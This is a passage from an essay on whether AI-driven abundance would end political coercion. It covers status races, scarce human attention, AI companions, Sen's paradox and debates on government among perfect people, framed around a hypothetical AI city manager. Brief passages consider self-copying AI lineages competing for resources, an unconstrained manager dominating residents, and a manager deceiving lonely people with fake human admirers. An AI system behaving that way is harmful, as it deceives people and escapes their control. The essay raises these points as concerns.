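When abundance reduces the cost of competing to 0.003, the tax has to be almost 5 to stop anyone, because the expense of competing no longer deters people. But there is also hardly any waste left to prevent, so the efficiency argument for the tax nearly disappears. If people compete through violin practice and dangerous climbs instead, a tax on spending has no effect on that competition. To restrain it, the manager would have to limit how long people practise or forbid them to climb.

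In the game, the tax benefits everyone. Frank argues that nobody would object to an arms treaty on the grounds that it limits its signatories' freedom to buy weapons, since that is why they signed it. But taxpayers who voted against the tax never agreed to it, and some of them would lose by it. One may want a big house because he has nine children. Another may be so good at getting ahead that she would win every race, and would prefer a payoff of 7 to one of 5. The tax takes from these two without their consent to benefit others, so it is a coercive trade-off, even if a government adopts it to end conflict over status.

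In a comment on Frank's proposal, Kashdan and Klein say that he disregards the burden of proof on anyone who proposes coercion. They also doubt that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things he would tax. The mixed survey results on leisure give this objection some force. Frank replies, in effect, that the losers in a spending race suffer tangible economic harm as well as hurt feelings, so limiting the race meets Mill's condition for interfering with liberty.

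A government might also refuse to count the desire for superiority. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, distinguish governments that give weight to people's concern for relative standing from governments that give it none. An AI manager told to maximise satisfaction would need an instruction on whether to count this concern, because if it counts Ada's pleasure in looking down on Ben, it may act to keep Ben in his lower position.

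### Many rankings

The most attractive reply is that people don't all have to compete on one scale. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others, so if one difference is levelled, they will base their self-esteem on another. He imagines a man who can sink 15 basketball shots in 150 and, because nobody else in his mountain village can sink more than one, thinks he is very good until a professional arrives. Nozick suggests that a society best avoids widespread differences in self-esteem when its members have no common ranking of what matters. For example, one person can be the best violinist on the street while a neighbour grows the best leeks.

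Suppose every resident of the example city joins k clubs, each with n members and one first place. There are then k/n first places per resident. If everyone belongs to ten clubs of 100, at most one resident in ten can be the best at something. Everyone could come first somewhere only if each resident joined at least as many clubs as a club has members, such as ten clubs of ten, and the first places were spread evenly. A city whose residents had enough leisure could manage that. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports Bostrom's idea that AI could design engaging tasks for people whose efforts the economy no longer needs. AI could presumably also design contests to go with them.

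Frank's claim that local rank matters most gives this reply some unintended support, since a resident who compares herself with nine friends may not mind what happens across the city. But she can't decide by herself which rankings other people admire. Bottan and colleagues' results suggest that people largely want the esteem of others, and if the whole city admires lakeside addresses, being the best of ten at growing leeks is little comfort. Having many rankings reduces the conflict only to the extent that people disagree about what is worth being good at. AI may also make the main contests more crowded. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human work to shift partly towards creations whose value rests on status as machines take over whatever can be measured.

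### Wanting rank less

Keynes instead expected that once accumulating wealth no longer served a social purpose, people would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and refer sufferers to specialists in mental disease. His hundred-year forecast runs to 2030, and admiration for the rich has not obviously faded. He did say that avarice would have to remain useful until then, so the change may still come later. Even if people came to despise avarice, they might compete over something else, such as how little they owned.

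Technology may offer a more direct method. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a "solved world" in which human nature becomes "fully malleable". A resident tired of envy could then ask to have it removed. In the game, if Ben stops valuing status, he has no reason to compete and loses nothing when Ada takes first place. She gets almost 10 if competing reduces her payoff only slightly, and neither has forced the other to do anything.

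Treating Ben against his will so that he no longer minds being last would be far worse than taxing his house. Even if he volunteers, he should first find out whether status in his city brings anything besides admiration, because he might be giving up the motive he needs to defend himself.

Bostrom discusses positional goods and control over other people as limits on what a solved world could provide, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underplays them. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that once one advanced AI system can copy itself faster than its copies die out, its descendants will multiply until they run into one another and compete for local resources, however much energy the civilisation commands. He doesn't predict that this competition will be hostile, but he thinks a future without it would be unstable, since a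 single fast-growing lineage could start it again.

This point is partly about resources and only partly about rank, but it explains why a general loss of ambition might not last. The few who stayed ambitious could end up with everything. A society could guard against that by forbidding unlimited copying, but it would then have to enforce the ban.

### Pride and power

Whether a loss of rank can justify coercion depends on what else is lost with it. Frank plays down the role of envy. He says that a family that does not keep up with its neighbours' spending on housing may have to send its children to below-average schools, and a country that falls behind in weapons may lose its independence. Both would have reason to compete even without envy.

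Coercion to limit the effects of rank is easier to defend when the lower-ranking person loses the ability to do something. If Ben has everything he had before and is merely annoyed that Ada's roof is higher, forcing her to lower it is hard to defend, because the same reasoning would let him forbid her to be cleverer than he is. If Ada's rank lets her take his place at the hospital or decide what he may publish, he has lost something that would matter even to a person without vanity. Coercion to stop her prevents harm to others, and most people who object to a tax on grand houses accept laws against bribing judges.

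Abundance can make rank matter less for some goods. When every child has an excellent tutor, a house near a good school is worth less to a parent, and when surgeons are plentiful, it doesn't matter who is first in the queue. Abundance cannot do this for power over other people. Drexler also found the desire for power harder to deal with than the desire for riches. If Ada has more say than Ben in what the manager does, giving them both more goods doesn't change that.

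Material abundance could give everyone a yacht and a private doctor, but it could not give everyone the best table in the restaurant or a senator who always returns their calls. The usual mistake is to promise that in future everyone will live like a billionaire. It is easy to spot by asking whether the things promised would still be worth having if everybody had them.

The manager of the example city could apply this by offering each of the 40,000 holdouts a house on the lake on condition that nobody ever finds out they live there. The woman who learned to swim in the lake would accept, while someone who wanted the address would refuse. Suppose 15,000 refuse. No amount of building will satisfy them, but they lose only prestige when other people get the houses, and that is a poor reason to evict the present occupants or tax them out. But if lakeside households also appointed the committee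 that instructs the manager, everyone without a house on the lake would have a serious complaint, including residents who dislike water. The city could address it by ending the lakeside households' power to appoint the committee and letting them keep their homes.

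## Attention, company and care from other people

A resident with no interest in coming first may still want a friend to visit her, a crowd to hear her sing, or a nurse to sit with her at night. Robots could do most of the nurse's physical work, but the resident may also want the nurse's company. The fifth step is to ask whether the scarce thing is another person's time or regard (noticing, valuing or choosing someone). If so, the manager cannot provide more of it without directing the people who supply it.

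### How much attention a city has

The million residents of the example city are each awake for about 16 hours a day, so they have 16 million hours of attention a day in total. Suppose each wants an audience of 100 people for one hour a day. The audiences would need 100 million hours, over six times what the residents would have even if they did nothing but listen.

If people listen to one speaker at a time, each hour of speech takes an hour of every listener's time. So if everyone speaks for an hour a day, the average audience equals the number of hours the average resident listens each day. If residents listen for two hours a day, the average audience is two people. A few speakers may draw thousands, but then most of the others will have no listeners.

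A 1,000-fold rise in output would do little to relieve the shortage of attention. If people gave up an eight-hour working day, the waking time they have for one another would double from eight hours to 16, but this gain could not be repeated. Recording a speech lets people hear it later, but listening takes just as long. A smaller population would ease the shortage of lakeside homes but not of attention, because each resident who left would reduce the attention available by 16 hours a day as well as reducing the demand for it.

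Company is easier to supply than an audience, since two friends who talk for an hour both get an hour of company. The city also has plenty of time for essential care. If it has 10,000 babies and each needs one adult awake nearby around the clock, that takes 240,000 hours a day, or 1.5% of the total. Attention is scarcest when it flows only one way, or when many people want it from the same person. If 5,000 residents want to have dinner with a particular singer, and she dines with a different one every night, the last of them will wait almost 14 years.

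### Why redistributing attention means directing people

When the manager gives a lake house to a new household, it may have to evict the occupant and keep other applicants out, but the household can then live there without anyone's further help. The manager can give a lonely stranger an hour of Ada's company only if Ada sits with him. If she doesn't want to, the manager would have to coerce her for the whole hour.

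Requiring every resident to spend five hours a week with someone lonely is more intrusive than most taxes. It controls where people are and what they do there, while an income tax takes part of what they earn but lets them choose their work.

Force can also spoil the company it obtains. Confiscated bread is as nourishing as any other, but while the manager can make Ada spend time with the stranger, it can't make her take an interest in him, and the stranger may well notice that she would rather be elsewhere.

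Paying her to visit would avoid force, but only if she wanted what the money could buy. She already has as many manufactured goods as she wants, so abundance may make company harder to hire. She might agree if the pay helped her outbid others for a lakeside home. She might also visit without pay, because she likes to be useful. The resident whose neighbours no longer need her furniture may find that some of them would welcome a visit.

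### The relational sector

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a large "relational sector" to develop, meaning the part of the economy where a human's involvement is part of the product's value. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care, hospitality and art. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. In the interview with Patel, Imas gives the example of a doctor whose patients will pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them, even though all the doctor's other tasks have been automated.

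Imas expects spending to shift next towards human services, based on how it has changed as countries grew richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2% do now, because food became cheap and people can eat only so much. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as their incomes rise, and the rest to changes in relative prices. Trammell thinks people may spend the money on new automated goods instead.

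Imas also has experimental evidence from work with Graelin Mandel. Participants bid real money on a physical art print. The researchers told some groups that a person had made it and others that AI had, and varied whether it was the only copy or one of 500. According to the essay, being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44% and that of the AI-made print by 21%.

In the interview, however, Imas says that the number of copies did not affect the value of the AI print. In both accounts, uniqueness mattered more when a person made the work, but the accounts differ on whether it mattered at all when AI made it.

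It is also unclear what the buyers of a unique print were paying for. In the interview, Imas suggests that it gives them a connection with the artist, which is lost when there are 500 copies. His earlier paper with Madarász, *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (2020), proposes that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In its experiments, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a random subset of people would be excluded from getting the product, although the product was the same and the participants were anonymous. If this explains the premium for a unique print, its buyers want to have what others lack, and the artist's attention matters less. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) also separates a premium for human work from a Veblen effect,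 in which a higher price itself makes people want a good more. It says that nobody has yet systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods in AI-saturated markets.

Other experiments give less reason to expect a premium for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people assess a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to give as much money and do as much work to finish it. In *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know which was which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The two figures were not statistically significantly different.

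Readers and players don't meet the maker of a story or a game, so these results may not apply to nurses. Imas admits that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He wants to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without a human doing each task. Even if people would pay much more for a human, that would not show that anyone has to be coerced, because enough people may be willing to do the work.

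### What companions have done for loneliness

AI companions could supply far more than 100 million hours of listening a day without directing anybody. Whether this would satisfy people who want human company is partly an empirical question.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with the games. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had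 proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

The trial therefore doesn't support the hope that a companion cures loneliness, or the fear that three weeks with one ruins people's friendships. It could have missed a modest effect of either kind, because a trial of 183 people in two roughly equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations and would probably miss a difference half that size. Earlier research suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, so three weeks was probably long enough for one to begin, but too short to show the effect of having one for years.

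Longer use may be less benign. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Such a link can be misleading if people who are already unhappy are more likely to seek out companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a sample of users, 90% of whom were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. But not all users lack human contact. Several interviewees in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) were married or had a partner.

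It would make sense for AI companions to be linked to less human contact, because an hour with a companion comes out of the same 16 million hours. If Ben is happy to spend his evenings with an AI, he needs less from Ada, but she also sees less of him. She is worse off if she liked his company, though nobody has coerced her. If the manager limited Ben's time with his companion for her sake, it would again be directing one person to keep another company.

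### Feeling heard and being chosen

Someone who wants to feel heard may be satisfied by anything that listens patiently, remembers what she said last week and replies sensibly. A machine might do this better than a tired friend. The evidence on loneliness is too thin to show that it will, but the wish to feel heard does not in itself require a human listener.

An AI companion can't satisfy the desire to be chosen by a particular person. If Ben wants Ada to spend her evening with him because she prefers to, her choice means something to him partly because she has only so many evenings and could have spent this one with somebody else. A companion that can talk to a million people at once gives up nothing by talking to Ben, and if its makers designed it to like whoever buys it, he has little reason to feel singled out.

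Perhaps engineers could build an AI with preferences of its own and limited time, which might turn Ben down. Being chosen by it could then mean something, but the manager couldn't guarantee that it would choose him without taking away its ability to refuse. Even if it did choose him, the regard he received wouldn't be Ada's.

A manager could supply convincing artificial admirers and let residents believe they were human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues that people who love AI-generated art think a human made it, so the deception might work. Ben would then wrongly feel that someone had chosen him, and he would probably object if he found out. Such an objection also helps identify the common mistake of offering a lonely person conversation without asking whose they want. If the person would feel cheated on learning who or what had supplied the conversation, then the supplier was part of what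 they wanted.

### When a want becomes a claim

Even though what Ben wants is scarce, nobody has to be coerced to provide it. The lakeside homes need a rule that decides who gets them, but attention already has a workable rule, which is that people decide how to spend their own time. Under that rule Ben has no claim to Ada's company, so her refusal takes nothing he was entitled to. Forcing her to spend time with him would also defeat his purpose if he wants her to choose him freely. The rule may still need force behind it, since the city has to stop him from following her home.

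A manager concerned only with total welfare might not accept this. Suppose an hour of Ada's company each week would save a stranger from misery and would only bore Ada a little. Ordering her to go would then seem to do more good than harm. One reply is that the manager should first look for a willing visitor, and in a city of a million people without jobs, it would often find one. If it couldn't, anyone who still objected to the order would have to say that Ada's time is hers even when somebody else needs it more. Most people seem to think this about friendship, but they make exceptions elsewhere.

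Children are the clearest exception. They can't look after themselves or find other carers, so the law makes parents provide for them and punishes neglect. If machines could raise children as well as parents do, much of the reason for this coercion would disappear. But nobody has raised a generation that way, and it would be reckless to assume that children don't need people who love them. The city would probably have enough volunteers to care for 10,000 babies, but an older child may want her own father even if he has lost interest in her. The manager could make him come home every evening, but that wouldn't make him fond of her.

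If the city held 200 trials a year, each with 12 jurors sitting for 40 hours, jury service would take 96,000 hours, less than six minutes per resident. But those hours would fall on 2,400 people, some of whom would rather not serve. Relying on volunteers could fill juries with people who enjoy judging others, so courts choose jurors at random and penalise those who fail to attend. Abundance would remove one hardship of serving, lost wages. An AI might reach more accurate verdicts, but it could not replace the jury if the defendant is entitled to have fellow citizens decide.

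A right to a political hearing can require much more time. If every resident of a city of one million could address the council for three minutes, the speeches would take 50,000 hours, or about 17 years of eight-hour days. An AI could read a million submissions and report their contents, which would be enough for a resident who only wants the council to know about a broken bridge, but not for one who thinks the people who govern her should have to listen to her themselves. Requiring councillors to hold hearings is mild coercion at most, since they accepted the duty with the office and can resign. If the AI manager makes the decision itself, it can listen to everyone, but residents may still want to be heard by a human with the power to overrule it.

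Most wants for company resemble that of a widow in the example city whose son has stopped visiting. If she mainly wants someone to talk to, the manager can offer her a companion or introduce her to neighbours who would enjoy knowing her. If she wants her son's company, it can make it easy for him to travel and, with her permission, tell him that she misses him. It could also make his food depend on a weekly visit. He would probably come, but she couldn't tell whether he wanted to.

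## Disagreement about how people should live

Suppose the widow's son stays away because she eats meat and he believes killing animals is murder. He has plenty of free evenings and would enjoy her company, so the quarrel is not over his time, and neither wants anything the other has. The sixth step is to identify disputes like this one by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if every good were free, including land and company.

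Abundance would settle part of the dispute over eating animals. If an AI manager can grow meat that nobody can tell from beef, people who eat animals only for the taste can stop without giving anything up. But grown meat wouldn't satisfy a man who hunts deer because his father did. Abundance may even widen the dispute. Hardly anyone now proposes to stop wolves from killing deer, partly because nobody could feed all the wolves some other way. Once robots can feed them, people who care about the suffering of deer will ask why the killing is still allowed.

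Abundance would also resolve some disputes about children but not others. When every child can have an excellent tutor, people have little reason to fight over school budgets. But suppose some parents don't want AI tutors for their children, because they think children should learn from people who love them, and their neighbours think those children will grow up ignorant. More tutors would not resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a child should have one.

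Some disputes over public space seem to be about beliefs but come from a shortage of room. People who want music in the square and people who want quiet may all be happy once the city has two squares. Another resident may object to the statue of a general in the first square because she thinks he was a murderer. A second square does not help her, because she wants her city to stop honouring him.

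Disputes about how people should live come from what Rawls called conflicting aims, so they would probably outlast scarcity. It is less clear that they call for force, since people might be able to leave one another alone.

### A book with unlimited copies

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that if you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. He showed that giving just two people the final say over one personal matter each can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, the first is better for society.

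Sen's best-known illustration is a pornographic book that one man, usually called Lewd, wants to read and another, called Prude, does not. Sen's version has only one copy. To rule out a shortage of books as the source of the problem, suppose the example city prints as many free copies as anyone wants. The two men rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
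| Best | Nobody reads it | Both read it |
| Second | Only Prude reads it | Only Prude reads it |
| Third | Only Lewd reads it | Only Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Both read it | Nobody reads it |

In G. A. Cohen's retelling, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude would rather read a book himself than have Lewd read it, because he thinks that is less dangerous. Lewd wants to enjoy the book, but he wants even more to corrupt Prude.

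If each man decides only about his own reading, Prude won't read the book whatever Lewd does. Not reading gets Prude his first choice rather than his second if Lewd doesn't read it, and his third rather than his worst if Lewd does. By the same reasoning, Lewd reads it whatever Prude does. So only Lewd reads, which both men rank third, although both rank "only Prude reads" second.

Ranking the outcomes for the whole city leads in a circle. "Nobody" ranks above "only Prude" because Prude has the say over his own reading and would rather not read. "Only Prude" ranks above "only Lewd" because both men prefer it. "Only Lewd" ranks above "nobody" because Lewd has the say over his own reading and would rather read. The fourth outcome, "both", ranks below "only Lewd", again because Prude would rather not read.

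Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, credit Fine with noticing in 1975 that Sen's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. Ada and Ben's race for status has the same structure. Abundance could reduce what they lose by racing, but Sen's example does not depend on the size of a loss or on any other quantity, so a 1,000-fold rise in output would not change it.

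Nobody has coerced anybody, though. Each man did as he liked, and the city might need force only to stop Prude from burning Lewd's copy. The example shows that people's wishes can conflict without scarcity, but not that anyone has to override them. If the manager had instructions to bring about whatever everybody prefers, it would have to coerce both men, making Prude read a book that disgusts him and keeping every copy in the city away from Lewd.

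### The contract reply

An obvious reply is that the two men could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Both would be better off, and both would have exercised their rights freely.

Each man, however, gains by breaking the agreement. Prude can turn the pages while thinking about something else, and Lewd can read the book in private. Abundance makes this peaceful settlement harder to keep. If there were only one copy, Prude could enforce Lewd's side of the bargain by keeping it, but with unlimited copies, somebody would have to watch Lewd for the rest of his life.

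Sen returned to the paradox in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), as Newey recounts in *Glen Newey on Amartya Sen’s The Idea of Justice*. Sen answers the contract reply by arguing that enforcing the contract would mean policing private life. An officer would have to check that Prude was reading, and a society that did this in the name of liberty would be threatening liberty. An AI manager could check at little expense, by tracking Prude's eyes and asking him about the plot, but Sen's objection would still apply because it concerns liberty rather than expense.

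Damages are a less intrusive way to hold people to a bargain. When a singer refuses to perform, courts usually make her pay damages instead of forcing her to sing. Prude could pay Lewd in the same way, but somebody would still have to find out whether Prude had done his reading, so damages answer only part of Sen's objection.

If the two men have signed, they consented to enforcement, at least at the time. If they haven't, the manager isn't entitled to impose the swap just because both would prefer it.

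Other replies deny that the city has to arrange the swap at all. Econlib describes the view that the paradox comes from "nosey" preferences about other people's lives, which a true liberal should not have. This may be good advice for Prude, but any large city will contain people who don't take it. Saari and Petron suggest, as one resolution, letting people decide a matter only if their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities", or serious harms, on others. This is attractive for pollution but riskier for matters of belief, because if Prude's horror counts as a harm, the neighbours' horror at pink walls may count too.

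*Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty, and lists Nozick among the critics. In Nozick's view, Prude's right to decide what he reads settles only that matter and does not rank outcomes for the whole city, so the circle never forms. Sen instead concluded in 1976 that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, as cited in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). On either view, the manager should not treat everyone's preference for an outcome as permission to bring it about by whatever means it chooses.

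### When the city needs one decision

Prude and Lewd can go their separate ways because the city doesn't need a common policy on what people read. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron named the situations where people do need one "the circumstances of politics", on the model of Rawls's circumstances of justice. They arise only when people disagree about what to do but still feel the need for a common decision or framework, whether or not resources are scarce.

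People often disagree about whether a matter needs a common decision at all. The hunter may say that anyone who dislikes hunting needn't hunt, and he thinks this lets everyone live as they please. The widow's son thinks the deer is a victim, so to him this is like saying that anyone who dislikes murder needn't commit it. He can't see leaving hunters alone as neutral. The parents who refuse AI tutors raise a similar problem, because their child hasn't chosen to go without one. A city that lets the parents decide has adopted a rule about children, just as it would by requiring a tutor.

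People will sometimes follow a common rule without being forced. Suppose a family gains 10 from living under the same rule as everyone else. If the rule goes against its beliefs, the family can follow its beliefs instead, gaining some amount v but losing the 10. It will comply willingly as long as v is less than 10. For the rule about which side of the road to drive on, v is close to zero. For a rule about killing animals, v might be 3 for one family and 30 for another, and the second family will obey only if forced.

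Abundance could make people more or less willing to comply. If defiance puts large shared gains at risk, growth makes them more willing, as Drexler argues. But today a man who falls out with his whole town may find that nobody will hire him or sell to him. In a city that supplies everyone regardless of how they behave, he can ignore his neighbours and still eat well. If that cuts what he gains by complying from 10 to 2, he will refuse when acting on a contrary belief is worth 3 to him. The manager could give him more reason to comply by threatening his supplies, but that would be coercion.

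### Kavka's argument about angels

People might defy common decisions even if they were not selfish or proud. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. The philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995). By "government" he meant a group that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of coercion and has enough power to maintain it. His angels have perfect motives but are not all-knowing, and his argument is roughly as follows.

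1. Honest, fair-minded people can still reach different conclusions about what justice requires.
2. Some of them will value other moral principles more than peaceful compromise.
3. An "uncompromiser", who settles disputes only on his own terms, gets the better of people who compromise.
4. People tend to adopt dispositions that work, so uncompromisers gradually take over and disputes fester.
5. A government can end these disputes. Its penalties give people a reason to yield, and those who yield know that it will hold the other side to the settlement as well.

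Kavka considers whether angels could avoid government by setting up binding arbitration and promising to respect the results. He answers that angels who put other values above agreement will either refuse to promise or break their promise when something more important is at stake. Enforcing the decisions by coercion would amount to having a government.

The fourth step is less secure than it looks. Suppose two people dispute something worth 10. If both compromise, each gets 5. If only one does, the other gets everything. If neither does and the unresolved quarrel still leaves each with 2, refusing to compromise is always the better choice, because it brings 10 instead of 5 against someone who compromises and 2 instead of nothing against someone who refuses. But if the quarrel leaves each with a loss of 4, compromising is better against someone who refuses. The population then settles where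 five out of nine people refuse to compromise.

Kavka adapted this part of the argument from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had described how "cheats" can displace "suckers". Kavka assumes that people's strategies don't affect how many disputes they have or with whom. An uncompromiser has fewer chances to win if neighbours learn to avoid him.

Even if uncompromisers don't take over, the first two steps cast doubt on the claim that abundance ends coercion, because neither depends on scarcity. Two people with perfect motives and unlimited goods could still disagree about whether anyone may shoot a deer, and each might think the matter too serious to give way.

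### Brennan and Freiman's reply

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman (2022) think such people would settle the matter without force. *Why not anarchism?* adapts Cohen's thought experiment about a camping trip. Friends share what they have, keep to the camp's rules and talk through their disagreements. They arm some of the campers with sharp sticks only after they begin to distrust and accuse one another. On this view, coercion is a response to bad behaviour, so perfect people would not need it.

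Brennan and Freiman describe several peaceful ways to settle disagreements. If a neighbour's woodworking spoils your nap, you can pay her to take up oil painting instead. Baseball players and teams that can't agree on a salary can take the question to private arbitrators, and good people would accept the ruling. Kavka's uncompromisers don't seem morally perfect, since they would trample on everyone else to get their way.

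Brennan's blog post *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, adds that Kavka needs an odd combination of claims: that it is permissible for angels to fight over their disagreement, that it is permissible for other angels to stop them, and that creating a state is the best way to stop them.

Brennan and Freiman also argue that a government would not solve the problem if uncompromisers did exist, because they would be the people most eager to control it, either to impose their principles or to stop others from imposing theirs. Losers who would peacefully accept the result of an election could also accept the result of a vote held without a state, and if they wouldn't, a state would only give them something new to fight over. Where neither arrangement is clearly better, Brennan and Freiman prefer the one without coercion, because coercion needs a justification.

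They also have an answer to Rawls, who thought just people would need enforcement to be sure that others were doing their share. Suppose a project needs $100 from each of 1,000 people, and an organiser promises that if too few contribute, those who did will get their money back with a $10 bonus. A contributor who values the project at more than $100 then gains whether it succeeds or fails. This could pay for a sea wall without taxes, but it could not settle whether hunting should be legal, because the two sides have no shared project to fund.

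Their other methods also fit some disputes better than others. Paying the woodworker will be hard if she already has every manufactured good she wants. The widow's son would object to paying people not to do something he regards as murder. An arbitrator can choose a salary halfway between two offers, but halving the number of deer that hunters may shoot would seem unfair to someone who thinks none should be shot.

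Brennan and Freiman disagree with Kavka mainly about how far a good person must compromise. Brennan and Freiman think good people have a duty to seek peaceful settlements, while Kavka thinks other duties may outweigh it. It is hard to believe that an honest opponent of slavery would have to obey an arbitrator's ruling in favour of it. Brennan and Freiman could reply that no good person would defend slavery, but for the sake of argument they allow their perfect people to be wrong about morality. Kavka seems to be right on this point, although a duty to resist a ruling does not by itself justify creating a state.

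Even if Brennan and Freiman are right, they offer little support for the claim that abundance ends coercion. They attribute peace to people's motives rather than to material output, as Marx does in Kandiyali's reading, and they take no stand on whether a society of people with those motives is feasible.

### Chahboun's defence of coercion

The debate so far is about whether good people would behave well without force. The political theorist Naima Chahboun argues in *The moral benefits of coercion* (2024) that coercive institutions would be justified in a society of morally perfect people, even apart from any effect on compliance. She claims that these institutions reduce the demands on people's wills and counter the structural domination that follows from differences in natural endowments.

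The first benefit would help a hunter who has accepted a ban that nobody enforces. He has to resist temptation every autumn, and enforcement would take part of that burden off him. The second would help a woman whose stronger neighbour never hits her because he is kind. Her safety depends on his staying kind unless a state would stop him from hitting her.

Philosophers in a tradition going back to Kant hold that people can't be free without a state to enforce their rights, however good or well-off they are. If that is correct, coercion would be necessary even among perfectly virtuous people living in abundance.

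The first benefit is only a modest reason to have a state, because people can often arrange the help for themselves. The hunter could ask the manager to lock his rifle away each autumn, much as employees sign up for Save More Tomorrow. He would have consented, and other hunters could decline.

The second benefit is harder to get by other means, since a weak person can't make a strong one ask to be restrained. But enforcement protects the weaker person by making her depend on the enforcer, which in the example city is the AI manager, far stronger than any resident. Chahboun's argument therefore supports force only where something limits how the manager can use it. Without such limits, the AI would dominate the residents even as it kept them from dominating one another.

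### Enforcing a rule and choosing it

The need for a common decision is distinct from the right to enforce it and the authority to make it. In *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, Estlund (2016) separates the need for a decision from the need for force. People with conflicting aims or convictions need some way to settle what happens. They may use rules backed by sanctions, but they may also, without any threat of punishment, follow a convention as long as most others do or keep to a standard because they believe in it. Estlund thinks philosophers too readily assume that a settlement has to come from government or the threat of sanctions.

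Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, argues that a justified law doesn't automatically bring a right to enforce it. He imagines a society of very good people who have law without anyone threatening them. A deliberative body publishes a code of property rules and revises it in response to objections. Most people follow the code because they see the value of having one. A resident who would do better under a different code still has a duty to obey, because a common code couldn't exist if people could ignore it whenever another one suited them better.

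Hughes thinks that in ordinary societies, the right to enforce a particular law depends on how many people would comply anyway, what effects enforcement would have, and whether dealing with violations is valuable enough to justify the risk of injuring innocent people. An AI manager that almost never accused the wrong person would reduce that risk, so by Hughes's test it might have a right to enforce rules that human police should not. More capable AI could therefore justify more coercion, even while abundance removed the temptation to steal.

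Having the power and even the right to enforce a rule doesn't give the manager authority to choose it. Kavka similarly says that a government, in his sense, must claim legitimacy but need not have it. Boettcher, in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, argues that political decision-making about society's basic institutions, rather than coercion itself, must be justifiable to the public. On his view, the manager would owe residents a justification for shaping those institutions even if it never had to threaten anyone.

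Madison also wrote that if angels governed men, there would be no need for controls on government. Kavka planned to argue against this too, and his account of angels suggests how he might have done it. If perfect people can disagree in good faith, an angel in power may still be mistaken, and residents who disagree with it may be right. The same applies to an AI manager with excellent values.

Suppose grown meat satisfies everyone in the example city except 50,000 people who still want to kill animals. The residents ban hunting by a procedure that most people accept. Of the 50,000, 45,000 comply because they accept the procedure too, and the other 5,000 keep hunting. Somebody may have to stop them, and the manager could probably do it gently, perhaps by sending drones to scare off the deer. Even if the manager has to stop the 5,000 hunters, it doesn't follow that the manager should have made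 the rule for them or for the other 995,000 residents.

People who say that somebody has to decide, and that an AI would do it well, often skip the question of why the AI should be the one to decide. If the residents disagree about whether deer feel pain, the AI manager may know the answer, and they would be foolish to ignore it. But the widow and her son both believe that deer feel pain, and they disagree about how much it matters. Perhaps a very capable AI would understand that better than they do. Even then, it could tell them what it thinks and why, and leave the vote to them.

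## What happened to political conflict as countries grew richer

The example city is imaginary, but many real countries have become much richer over the past century. If abundance makes people stop fighting, even a modest amount should have reduced conflict somewhat. The seventh step is to check the arguments against these countries' political history, asking whether growth reduced political conflict or only moved it from income to values.

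### Inglehart's generations

In 1971 the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart predicted that prosperity would slowly change what Western Europeans wanted from politics. He revisited the prediction in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), using 35 years of surveys.

His theory combines two hypotheses. One is that people give priority to whatever they most urgently lack, so those who fear hunger or violence put money and order first, while those who take survival for granted care more about autonomy and self-expression. The other is that people largely settle their basic values by adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as younger people replace older ones, and an economic boom begins to affect elections only 15 or 20 years later.

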